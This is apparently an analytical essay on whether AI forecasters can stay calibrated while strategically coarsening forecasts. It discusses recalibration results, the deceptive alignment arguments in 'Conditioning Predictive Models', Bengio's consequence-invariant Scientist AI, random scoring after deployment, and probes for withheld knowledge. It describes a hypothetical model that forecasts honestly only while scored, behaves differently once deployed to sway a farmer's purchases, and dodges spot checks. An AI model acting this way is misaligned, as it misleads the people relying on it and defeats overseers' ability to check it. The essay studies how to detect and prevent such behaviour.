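In other tests, some gains did carry over. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet on Polymarket events, and it also improved on the separate FutureX benchmark. More of its skill may have carried over because both sets cover fairly near-term public events and AlphaBet could search for facts it lacked. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method for training models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Training on mathematics problems with this method improved calibration on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on TriviaQA's trivia questions.

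On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, every method tested in *CALIBER* was right only about 5% of the time. With the larger of two models, a rival method had a lower calibration error, but CALIBER was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. At that accuracy, a model can be almost perfectly calibrated by always stating 5% confidence, so calibration alone is a poor measure of success on unfamiliar questions. Xu and colleagues' survey of forecasting agents lists calibration under distribution shift among the field's open needs, but these results suggest that refinement needs at least as much attention.

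### Recalibrating on the new questions

If a developer has outcomes for some of the new questions, they can relabel the model's forecasts to match them. As before, this repairs calibration but can't separate cases that received the same forecast. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that relabelling increases the grouping loss if it merges forecasts that had different event frequencies, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

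Igoe and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by one constant and adds another. They fitted the constants on half of each field's test questions and applied them to the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows the averages for two general-purpose models that were not trained on the benchmark.

| Model | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | AUC |
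|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.752 |
| Claude Opus 5, rescaled | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rescaled | 0.206 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.736 |

Before rescaling, both models scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, even though they ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Rescaling with two constants per field removed nearly all the miscalibration. Resolution changed only because rescaling moved some forecasts into different bins. Improving it properly would require learning which hypotheses in a field should get different forecasts, which takes far more than two constants.

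The constants must also be fitted to questions like the ones being forecast. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), citing a 2019 study, describes recalibration with a single temperature as strong on familiar data but fragile when the data shift. Igoe and colleagues note that their own procedure can't be used for a new type of experiment with no past outcomes. For questions that resolve decades from now or never, a developer has no outcomes for fitting the constants or even for checking whether the forecasts are calibrated.

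## Would a model scored in training coarsen once deployed?

Two models that give the same answers to every scored question get the same score, even if they answer other questions differently. Suppose one model honestly forecasts 80% or 20% in the original town on every day, past and future. A second model does the same through the end of 2026, then switches to the cover seller's plan, forecasting 60% on three days in four and 20% on the rest. If a developer scores both on weather from before the switch, they will get the same score under any strictly proper rule. Putting more weight on the score or adding training days from the same period doesn't help, because the expected scores are equal.

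The second model needs some way to tell training from use, because identical inputs would produce the same forecast, or the same random mix of forecasts. The date alone can be enough. A developer can only train on events that have already resolved, so questions asked after release have later dates than the training questions. Other possible cues include a reader's name, the wording of the question and a search archive that runs up to today.

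If the cue is unreliable, switching worsens the model's training score. The cover seller's plan adds 0.06 to the expected Brier score on the days when the model uses it. If the model mistook one training question in 100 for a real reader's question, the plan would add 0.0006 to its average score. This small penalty would give the honest model the better training score, where the two would otherwise tie.

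When the scores tie, which model the developer gets depends on what the model learned earlier, which solutions training tends to find, and how the developer chooses between finished models. For example, a developer might train several equally accurate forecasters and keep the one that sells the most cover. This selects for a stake in the farmer's decision, even though the developer trained each one only on the score.

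A model can also lose refinement by accident on unfamiliar questions, as the models tested on new fields of biology did. To coarsen its forecasts strategically only once deployed, a model must have a goal that coarse forecasts help it achieve and a way to tell when nobody is scoring it.

### Could prediction training give a model aims of its own?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that if we know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, we can't safely use it for anything, because it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs. To narrow the possibilities, they compare the internal processes that could make a language model good at predicting text. They set aside those they expect to fall behind as models improve, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb, and are left with five.

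Two of the five only predict. One has a fixed idea of how people collected its data, and the other keeps working out where its data might be coming from. Another two pursue accuracy as a goal. One minimizes its loss on the current prediction, so it would answer as if it were still in training and should stay honest in use. The other maximizes its accuracy over the long run, so it might give a poor forecast now to make later events easier to predict, much as the newspaper did with the bank run.

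The remaining process is a deceptively aligned agent, one that has a different goal and predicts well only so that training won't change that goal. If such an agent could tell that scoring had stopped, the score would no longer affect its decisions, and any stake in what the reader does would be enough to make it coarsen its reports.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training might produce a deceptive model. In one, the model learns a rough substitute for the intended goal early on. It later understands the intended goal well enough to see that pursuing that goal during training protects the substitute. In the other, training favours simple solutions, and a simple long-term aim is easier to encode than the intended goal. A model with such an aim can work out what its trainers want whenever it needs to.

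Both routes depend on the intended goal being complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that understands the world perfectly, because somebody still has to specify what counts as a preference. Predicting the next word is a simple goal by comparison, because almost all the difficulty lies in understanding the world. A deceptive model must understand the world too, so deception saves little or nothing. This is the main reason Hubinger and colleagues consider prediction the easiest case they know of for giving a model the intended goal.

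However, a predictor also needs a rule for what counts as the data it is predicting. A model trained on Polymarket questions, for example, could learn to forecast the events or how Polymarket will settle the questions. The two almost always agree on past questions but might not on future ones. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a power-seeking aim could be a compact way to specify such a rule. But a deceptive model also has to specify how to measure progress towards its own aim, which makes it less compact. They suggest collecting training data as simply as possible, so that the intended rule is easy to learn.

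They give two more reasons for optimism, though neither is permanent. First, predicting text gives a model little reason to learn about its own situation, but that knowledge eventually helps it predict some text, such as text about AI companies. Second, predicting text gives the model no direct reason to care about anything beyond the current prediction. But people plan ahead, so a model that predicts people well needs some machinery for long-term planning, and further training could repurpose that machinery.

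Hubinger and colleagues consider this especially likely if developers add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training reinforces those that earn high rewards. AlphaBet and the models that Turtel and colleagues trained on five scores all learned this way. Training still rewarded them for prediction, so the goal stayed fairly simple, and AlphaBet's reward for a forecast didn't depend on anything the model did later. But AlphaBet had to plan a search of up to 200 steps, which encourages thinking ahead more than predicting the next word does.

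A forecaster could also acquire a stake in the effects of its answers without deceiving anyone. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people means training them to "care" about the consequences of their answers. Developers often build forecasters from models already trained this way. If such a model still tried to please people in conversation but not in the format used for scoring, it could be precise in training and still give every worried user the same reassuring number.

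*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some models already act differently when they recognise a test.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues make a case for confidence, but it applies to a new kind of forecaster, the Scientist AI Predictor. They give requirements for it but no finished algorithm. The Predictor would take a statement in ordinary language and some context, and return a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of the statement given a fixed dataset and a broad set of starting assumptions about how the world might work.

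The dataset separates facts from claims. It could record "the Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, but would record a statement from the Flat Earth Society only as something the society said. The model then has to explain why someone made a claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will stop the model from imitating the people it reads about and adopting their aims.

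Training minimizes a penalty that is zero only when every probability matches the posterior. This is similar to a strictly proper score, but training can also use questions without known outcomes, by penalizing probabilities that contradict each other. For example, suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a storm front, an 80% chance of rain with a front and a 20% chance without one. These imply a 50% chance of rain overall, so if the model gives 30% instead, training can penalize the contradiction without knowing whether it rained.

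The central requirement is that training must be consequence-invariant, which means it must not reward or penalize a model for what its forecasts bring about, either when adjusting the model or when choosing which version to keep. The model may still learn to predict the effects of its own forecasts. Developers can't choose a version because it sells the most cover. They also can't choose one because its forecasts prove most accurate in use, since a forecaster can improve its accuracy by making events more predictable. They can use what happened after release only as ordinary data for a later training run.

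Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. If a relabelling of possible futures leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, training must treat a model and its relabelled counterpart alike.

In one example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range comes true, so they are all equally accurate. A forecaster trying to hold the counter at 5 would forecast more than a 50% chance of moving up whenever the counter was below 5, including at both 3 and −3. Swapping up and down turns 3 into −3, so a forecaster that is unchanged by the swap must give chances of moving up at 3 and −3 that add up to 100%. They can't both be above 50%, so it can't steer the counter to 5. It could still steer the counter to 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is.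 The symmetry requirement applies to the training process, so individual models produced during training can still break the symmetry by making errors.

### How rare are dangerous forecasters?

Training could produce a dangerous model by accident even if it never rewards the model for the consequences of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail that withholds any forecast the model predicts would make a specified harm much more likely. They call a model dangerous if releasing its remaining forecasts would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing none.

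Let R be the largest share of dangerous models at any level of loss before training starts, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share at the same level of loss. Then at every stage of training

P(dangerous model) ≤ C × R.

At each level of loss, the share of dangerous models is at most C × R, so the average share over all levels is also at most C × R. This completes the proof, but showing that C and R are small is difficult.

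The argument about R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the model screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users requires it to pass 100 dangerous replies for each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of models made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only a fraction 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000 would make them all. Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

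Mistakes in a neural network are unlikely to be independent, because one change to its parameters can alter thousands of answers. If one untrained network in a billion had a flaw that made it underestimate every risk to lonely users, and that flaw alone made it dangerous, R would be at least 10^−9. That is far larger than 10^−20,000, so training could more easily make dangerous models common.

The argument about C is that nothing in the training signal points towards dangerous models, so training could favour them only if being dangerous correlated by chance with something that does affect training, such as how well a model fits the data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Finding many dangerous models at one level of loss would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

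They also assume that the dataset and starting assumptions are neutral, and that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Their separate argument for accuracy requires the model's forecasts to approach the posterior on the questions people ask after deployment. The model that switches plans at the end of 2026 doesn't meet this requirement, and its scores on earlier questions can't show this.

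### Does the argument cover coarse forecasts?

The argument about rarity applies better to elaborate deception than to vagueness. Bengio and colleagues point out that forecasting 50% for everything is consequence-invariant, because relabelling the future doesn't change the forecasts. This behaviour also isn't rare at the start of training, because the cautious initialization they describe puts a network's forecasts close to 50%. Training must remove this vagueness question by question, and it may not do so for questions unlike those it covers.

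Their definition of danger could also miss coarsening, because it compares having a forecast with having none. Under the cover seller's plan, the farmer pays no more on average than without forecasts, so the plan does no harm in this sense if harm is measured by the farmer's costs. The no-regret guarantee means the same is true of any calibrated forecaster whose reader responds sensibly.

Bengio and colleagues also restrict the argument to harms that a single mistaken forecast is unlikely to cause. But one coarse forecast may be enough to change a decision, for example if a government will act on a 50% chance of a flood but not on a 45% chance.

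But the argument is stronger against a sustained strategy. To follow the cover seller's plan with many farmers, a model must find out each farmer's threshold, merge the right days in the right proportions and stay honest whenever somebody is scoring. Random vagueness would rarely produce this pattern, and consequence-invariant training would never reward the pattern for selling more cover. Such training therefore makes strategic coarsening less likely but doesn't guarantee a refined forecast.

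### Withholding without lying

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, concedes that a Scientist AI might know things and not report them. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Bengio treats the model as answering "true", "false" or "unknown". With enough data and computing power, a confident "true" or "false" should be trustworthy, but the model might answer "unknown" about something it had worked out.

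Bengio argues that this is good enough for safety. A guardrail can block an action when it is unclear whether the action is harmful. But someone who relies on the model for information can still be worse off when it leaves information out. The farmer who hears "50%" every day can lose more than one who hears the honest forecasts, even though the constant forecaster has never made a confident false claim.

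Most forecasts concern events that aren't certain either way, so Bengio suggests asking about the probability itself. In the town, we could ask whether the posterior chance of rain is between 75% and 85%. This question has a definite answer, which is yes on 80% days. A confident "no" would be a lie, but the model could still answer "unknown", which would leave the farmer no better off.

The 2026 paper closes part of this gap, but not through its property of "epistemic caution", which restricts only overconfidence. At a tolerance of 10 percentage points, for example, a forecast violates this property if it is above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. A forecast of 50% satisfies it whatever the posterior is. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that a model could satisfy it while holding knowledge in its hidden layers that it never reveals in its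 answers.

The training target is stricter because only the posterior gets a penalty of zero, so reporting 50% when the posterior is 80% counts as an error. If the model's forecasts approach the posterior on the questions people ask, then for nearly all of those questions it will eventually report everything the posterior implies about the event. But this convergence is assumed only in the limit of unlimited computing power. Before that limit, a vague answer might mean that the model hasn't finished computing the result, or that it has and is withholding it.

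As a further safeguard, the design includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language. The model's probabilities for those statements feed into its forecast. This should reveal some hidden knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge the model can't put into words could stay hidden, and they describe the ELK problem as "not fully resolved". The newer argument therefore rules out withholding only if its assumption about convergence holds.

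### What critics object to

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and others, presented an earlier version of the proposal. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter raised a related problem. The commenter argued that several models of the world might fit all the data and still give different answers to our questions, and that a superintelligent system could pick among them without our being able to tell. The exact posterior leaves no such choice, because it averages over the possible models, weighting each by its plausibility given the data. But a trained network only approximates the posterior, and its errors might favour one model.

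The same commenter thought that the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems, and that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might learn to deceive. Another participant replied that the risk depends on how closely training is tied to outcomes. A system that learns from a company's share price over several years is very likely to become an agent, while one that learns only from whether its answers are right, and not from what they cause, is much less likely to. Scoring forecasts of past events is close to the safer end of this range.

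A third commenter pointed out that agency is useful, so a system without it may need more computing power to reach the same level of ability. That extra computing power could make agency more likely again, and the commenter didn't know which effect would be larger.

Other critics doubt the plan as a whole. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that it will run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics also think the approach would be less sound in practice than on paper and could arrive too late to matter because other AI systems are advancing quickly.

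The argument is also only partly reassuring about existing forecasters. Bengio and colleagues don't want to build the Predictor from an existing language model, but AlphaBet and the other forecasters described earlier started from one. Training on past events may not remove aims the language model had already acquired.

### Scoring some of the forecasts in use

A developer could keep scoring the model after release by randomly sampling a share ρ of the forecasts that readers receive and scoring them once the events resolve. If the developer samples after the model has answered, the model can't know which forecasts will be scored. The model that switches to the cover seller's plan then no longer ties with the honest one, because its expected score is worse by 0.06ρ per forecast.

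Scoring a deployed model's forecasts affects them only if the developer uses the scores for further training or the model already aims to score well.

For a model that does care about its score, scoring a share ρ of its forecasts has the same effect as multiplying the weight on the score, α, by ρ. In the 20/80 town with a farmer who buys cover at 50%, the model then does better by saying 50% every day if the commission v is above 0.18ρα. With ρ at 5%, a commission just over 0.009α is enough. The developer could restore the original expected penalty by multiplying each drawn score by 20. This works if the model cares only about its average score and not about how much that score varies.

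If the scores feed further training, a small ρ mostly slows learning. On 80% days, as with the rare questions earlier, it takes about 28 scored forecasts to show clearly that saying 80% beats saying 50%. With ρ at 5%, that takes about 570 forecasts after deployment. Telling 45% days from 55% days would take about 32,000. Multiplying the drawn scores by 20 doesn't reduce these numbers, because it magnifies the noise as much as the advantage.

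Hubinger and colleagues call it "highly fraught" to rely on occasional checks to contain a deceptive model, and would rather prevent such models from arising. The model might predict when a check is coming, cause a catastrophe with a single answer, or find another way around the checks. It could also take the chance that a particular answer won't be checked, which is 95% for any given forecast when ρ is 5%. Drawing forecasts after the model has answered solves only the first of these problems. Even if the developer draws a coarse forecast, one outcome proves little, since rain and dry weather are both unsurprising after a forecast of 60%.

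Scoring forecasts that people have acted on also conflicts with consequence-invariant training. In the bank example, a forecast of 20% has a better expected score than the honest 30%, because it makes a run less likely. Reducing ρ shrinks this advantage, but a forecaster that maximizes only its expected score will still choose 20% over 30%.

The developer could instead hide a random share of the forecasts from readers and score only those. Nobody can act on a hidden forecast, so it can't influence the event or earn a commission. If the model can't distinguish in advance which forecasts will be hidden, it has to give the same answer whether or not a forecast is hidden. With ρ at 5%, forecasting 50% every day in the 20/80 town would benefit the model if v were above about 0.0095α, almost the same threshold as before. But the farmer would go without a forecast on one day in 20, which costs an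 average of 0.75 a day when cover costs 50.

Hiding forecasts also changes which forecast scores best. For a bank run, it would be the chance of a run if the newspaper published nothing, which may differ from the chance once people have read the forecast, whereas the chance of rain is the same either way.

Neither kind of scoring applies to questions that never resolve, for which ρ is always zero. A model that can recognise these questions can still score the same as an honest forecaster, however coarse its answers to them are.

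## Can a reader tell that a forecast is coarser than it need be?

A developer can score a model's forecasts, retrain the model and examine its internal activity. A farmer usually has only past forecasts and the weather that followed. The farmer can use these to detect miscalibration, but not to tell whether a calibrated forecaster held information back.

### Why the record isn't enough

Suppose rain in one town is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, and an honest forecaster says 50% every day. In a second town it also rains on a random half of the days, but the forecaster has a radar that always shows the day's weather in advance, and says 50% anyway. Both records contain only 50% forecasts, followed by rain half of the time in no particular order. Any test that uses only forecasts and outcomes is equally likely to fail either forecaster, however long the records are.

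The same ambiguity affects every forecast between 0% and 100%. If a calibrated forecaster says p, the chances given what it knows only have to average p over the days when it says p. They could all equal p, or each could be either 0% or 100%. Withholding what it knows could therefore worsen the forecaster's average Brier score on those days by anything from 0 to p(1 − p). The upper limit is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.0475 for a forecast of 95%, so the possible loss is largest for forecasts near 50%.

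In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman points out that several calibrated predictors can give the same case different probabilities. Calibration therefore doesn't show the limits of the information available about that case. This matters, for example, to a doctor who may have to show that nobody could have made a better decision with the same evidence.

A poor score also doesn't show that a forecast is coarser than it need be, because the best possible score depends on the information available to the forecaster. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best possible for the coin-like weather, but the forecaster with the radar could have scored 0. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares language models that answered Polymarket questions without any articles against two benchmarks: a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of the event, and the other models' forecasts on the same questions.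 Beating the constant forecast shows that a model adds information, and losing to another model shows that a better forecast was possible, but neither comparison measures what the losing model knew.

### Testing with yesterday's weather

A reader can learn more with information from outside the record. In the original town, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 80%. Suppose the forecaster says 50% every day for 100 days, and the farmer sorts those days by the previous day's weather.

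| Day before | Days | Days with rain | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Dry | 50 | 10 | 20% |

If 50% were the true chance every morning, the two frequencies would differ only by luck. With 50 days in each group, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points, so a gap of more than 20 points would be unusual, and the actual gap is 60. The farmer can conclude that yesterday's weather helps predict rain even when the forecast is the same, and that forecasts of 80% and 20% would have improved the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16.

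A residual-predictability test checks whether side information still predicts the outcome among cases with the same forecast. The multicalibration auditors and grouping-loss estimates described earlier use the same idea.

The side information must be available before the forecast is made, because evening puddles would "predict" that day's rain perfectly. The reader should also choose the test in advance or confirm the result on new days. Someone who tries 100 irrelevant clues at the usual 5% significance level will find about five that seem to work.

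Small differences between the true chances take much longer to detect. If the chances were 45% and 55%, the gap would take about 400 days to reach two standard errors. If they were 49% and 51%, it would take about 10,000 days, or 27 years.

If the test finds a pattern, someone who had the side information and knew how to use it could have made a finer forecast. Other information might still have helped even if the test finds no pattern. In an earlier example, it rains exactly when the winds on the coast and in the hills differ. Testing a constant 50% forecast against either wind alone would find no pattern, although the two winds together determine the weather.

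### Could the forecaster have done better?

Finding a pattern doesn't show that the forecaster knew about it. The 50% forecaster may not have known yesterday's weather, or may have known it without realising that wet days tend to follow wet days.

Even a more revealing pattern can have an innocent explanation. When cover costs 60, the cover seller says 60% on all the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and 20% on the rest. The test would show that the 60% forecasts mix two kinds of day. But an honest forecaster could produce the same record, including the same relationship with yesterday's weather, if it had an instrument that recognised half of the 20% days and gave no reading on other days. The chance of rain without a reading would be 60%, so the forecaster would say 60% on those days.

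The reader could try to tell the seller from the honest forecaster by changing the price of cover. If cover costs 70, the seller's best calibrated plan is to say 70% on all the 80% days and on a fifth of the 20% days, while the honest forecaster would still say 60% and 20%. This is easier to test on an AI model than on a person, because we can give the model the same articles and question many times and change only what we tell it about the farmer.

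If the forecasts then change with the farmer's threshold, a lack of evidence can't be the cause, since the evidence was the same each time. But the model might not be trying to sell cover. It might, for example, have a habit of repeating numbers that appear in the question. A forecast that stays the same doesn't rule out strategy either, because the model might recognise the experiment or have a stake in some other decision.

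### Calibeating: repairing a forecast without losing its refinement

If a forecaster is refined but miscalibrated, the reader can repair its forecasts as they arrive. Foster and Hart (2022) give a simple method in *Calibeating*. Each morning, the reader looks up all earlier days on which the forecaster gave the same forecast as today, and replaces today's forecast with the frequency of rain on those days. If the forecaster has said 90% on ten earlier days and it rained on six of them, the reader uses 60%. The first time a number appears, the reader can choose any replacement.

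The name means beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least its calibration loss. If the forecaster uses k different numbers over t days, the repaired forecasts satisfy

repaired Brier score − forecaster's refinement loss ≤ k(ln t + 1)/t.

The person with the poor barometer who says 90/10 has a Brier score of 0.33, of which 0.24 is refinement loss. With two numbers and 1,000 days, the bound is 0.016, so the repaired score is at most about 0.24 + 0.016 = 0.256. After 10,000 days, the bound falls to 0.002.

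To see why, consider the days on which the forecaster gave a particular number. The refinement loss compares each day's outcome with the final average for those days, which the reader doesn't know yet, so the reader uses the average so far. Foster and Hart show that the ith such day adds 1/i times that day's squared error to the difference between the two totals. Over n such days, the difference is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. This bound grows so slowly that the average difference per day approaches zero.

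The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the original forecasts, but the forecaster must reuse its numbers. If every forecast is different, the reader has no earlier days with the same forecast to average. A reader of very precise AI forecasts would therefore have to round them first, which can lose some refinement.

Like any relabelling, calibeating can't create refinement from the forecasts alone. If a strategic forecaster is calibrated and says 50% every day, there is no calibration error to correct.

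The method uses each forecast only as a label, so the label doesn't have to be a probability. Foster and Hart give "a nice day" as an example. The farmer could use the labels "50% after a wet day" and "50% after a dry day". The repaired forecasts would then approach 80% and 20%, with the improvement coming entirely from yesterday's weather.

### Adding a second forecaster

A second forecaster can serve as side information in the same way. The reader sorts days by both forecasts together and uses the running average for each combination. If the combinations separate days better than the first forecaster did alone, the first forecaster left out something that the second one revealed. This slows learning, because two forecasters who each use 11 numbers can produce 121 combinations, and the bound grows in proportion.

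*Proper Calibeating*, the 2026 sequel, examines whether these guarantees hold for all bounded proper scores. This excludes the log score, which the earlier paper handles with a modified method. If a forecaster's calibration loss approaches zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every other bounded proper score. But calibeating under the Brier score doesn't always carry over to the others, as Foster and Hart show with a ten-day example.

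| Number of days | Weather | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | Dry | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | Dry | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | Rain | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | Rain | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | Dry | 80% | 0% |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. B has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but A has a slightly better spherical score. As with the newcomer with a radar, neither forecaster is a garbling of the other. A reader who hears both can tell for certain whether it will rain. When B says 50%, it rains if A says 80% and stays dry if A says 20%.

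A stronger requirement, complete calibeating, does not depend on the choice of score. A forecaster must be calibrated across each set of cases that share the same pair of forecasts, its own and the reference forecaster's. B fails this test against A, because it never rains when B says 50% and A says 20%. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster who passes the test scores at least as well as the reference under every bounded proper score. A reader of that forecaster can then ignore the reference without loss in any decision with bounded payoffs.

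The simple running average has a weaker guarantee. It works for every proper score whose penalty changes smoothly with the forecast, but may not work for a reader who acts at a sharp threshold. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the farmer buys cover when the forecast is 50% or more. If the first forecast is 50%, the running average is 50% before every dry day and below 50% before every wet day, so the farmer makes the wrong choice every day. Complete calibeating avoids this by running a separate randomised calibration procedure for each of the reference forecaster's numbers.

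A reader could therefore require an AI forecaster to pass this test against a public forecast. Passing would show only that the AI's forecasts are at least as refined as the public forecast. A procedure with no information about the weather beyond the public forecast and past outcomes can also pass. If the AI fails, the reader learns that the public forecast contains something the AI's forecasts lack, but not whether the AI had noticed it. And if the two forecasters have the same stake and blur their forecasts on the same days, comparing them may reveal nothing.

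### Reading the model's internal activity

With access to the model, we can look for distinctions that are present inside it but missing from its answer. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Researchers train it on past cases to predict the outcome, or whether the model's answer was right, and test it on new cases. If the probe separates the new cases better than the model's stated probabilities do, the internal activity contained useful information that those probabilities left out.

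Better calibration alone doesn't show that a forecast is coarser than it need be, because relabelling could have produced it. A higher AUC is stronger evidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for three language models that answered questions about news events in their own words. The probes predicted whether each answer would turn out to be right.

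| Model | AUC, stated | AUC, probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Eternis-Forecaster's developers had trained it to forecast. Its probe was better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so this test found no sign of hidden refinement. The GLM models had no such training, and their probes did separate right answers from wrong ones better. Some of that advantage could have come from answers or probabilities the models had already written in their reasoning. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the AUC gain was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose interval included zero.

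Forecasting training may have closed the gap in Eternis-Forecaster, but the models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't establish this. Ye and colleagues made AlphaBet by training GLM-4.5-Air, so repeating the probe test on AlphaBet would be more informative.

Reading the model's written reasoning is a less reliable check. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from Eternis-Forecaster's evidence one at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107.

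Other studies find similar gaps outside forecasting. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested five open models on factual, mathematical and logical questions. Probes that read the models' activity after they answered had an AUC 0.07 to 0.15 higher than the models' stated confidence. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to find the correct option and another to find the option the model would choose. The models' activity contained both signals, which often pointed to different options.

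### What the probe may have learned for itself

The main weakness of this inference is that the probe learns from outcomes too. Suppose a model reads that yesterday was wet, and forecasts 50% as always. Its internal activity may carry a trace of the word "wet". A probe trained on 1,000 days can learn that this trace goes with an 80% chance of rain, even if the model never learned that a wet day makes rain more likely the next day.

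One control is to train a similar classifier on the text alone. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested whether a small model (0.6 billion parameters) could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model output "yes" every time. A probe on its internal activity had an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of the words shared by the conclusion and premises. A probe still reached 0.828 when the premises came from a different problem, so much of the signal came from the conclusion's wording rather than from checking the logic.

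In a task where models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier needed only the visible text. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a classifier using ten surface features of the answer, such as its length, had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes.

Villuri and colleagues also found that most of the small model's apparent hidden knowledge was already in its output probabilities. The model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the gap was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones and separated the two with an AUC of 0.887. Moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe improved the AUC by a further 0.076, but by only 0.008 for a model with 8 billion parameters. A reader who can see the output probabilities may therefore recover most of what a probe would find.

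If a probe finds nothing, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. Probes also transfer poorly. Kale trained probes to predict confidence before the model answered, and they did much worse on a different kind of question, such as mathematics instead of factual recall. This is a problem for forecasts about distant or hypothetical events, where there are no outcomes to train a new probe on.

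### Inability or choice?

Even a convincing probe result doesn't show that the model chose to withhold anything. The small model's bias towards "yes" was already present before its developers trained it to follow instructions, so training it to please users can't have created the bias. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme failure. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in those samples. They attribute this to limits in how models generate text, which can leave a model unable to express an answer even when it contains the information needed.

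None of these experiments gave the model a stake in what a reader would do. To look for strategic coarsening, a researcher could combine the probe with the earlier change of price. The model would receive the same weather evidence each time, but different descriptions of the farmer's costs. Suppose a probe trained across all the descriptions could still separate the 80% days from the 20% days, but the model merged them only when that would sell more cover. Inability would then be a poor explanation, because the model reported the distinction whenever the farmer's decision didn't depend on it.
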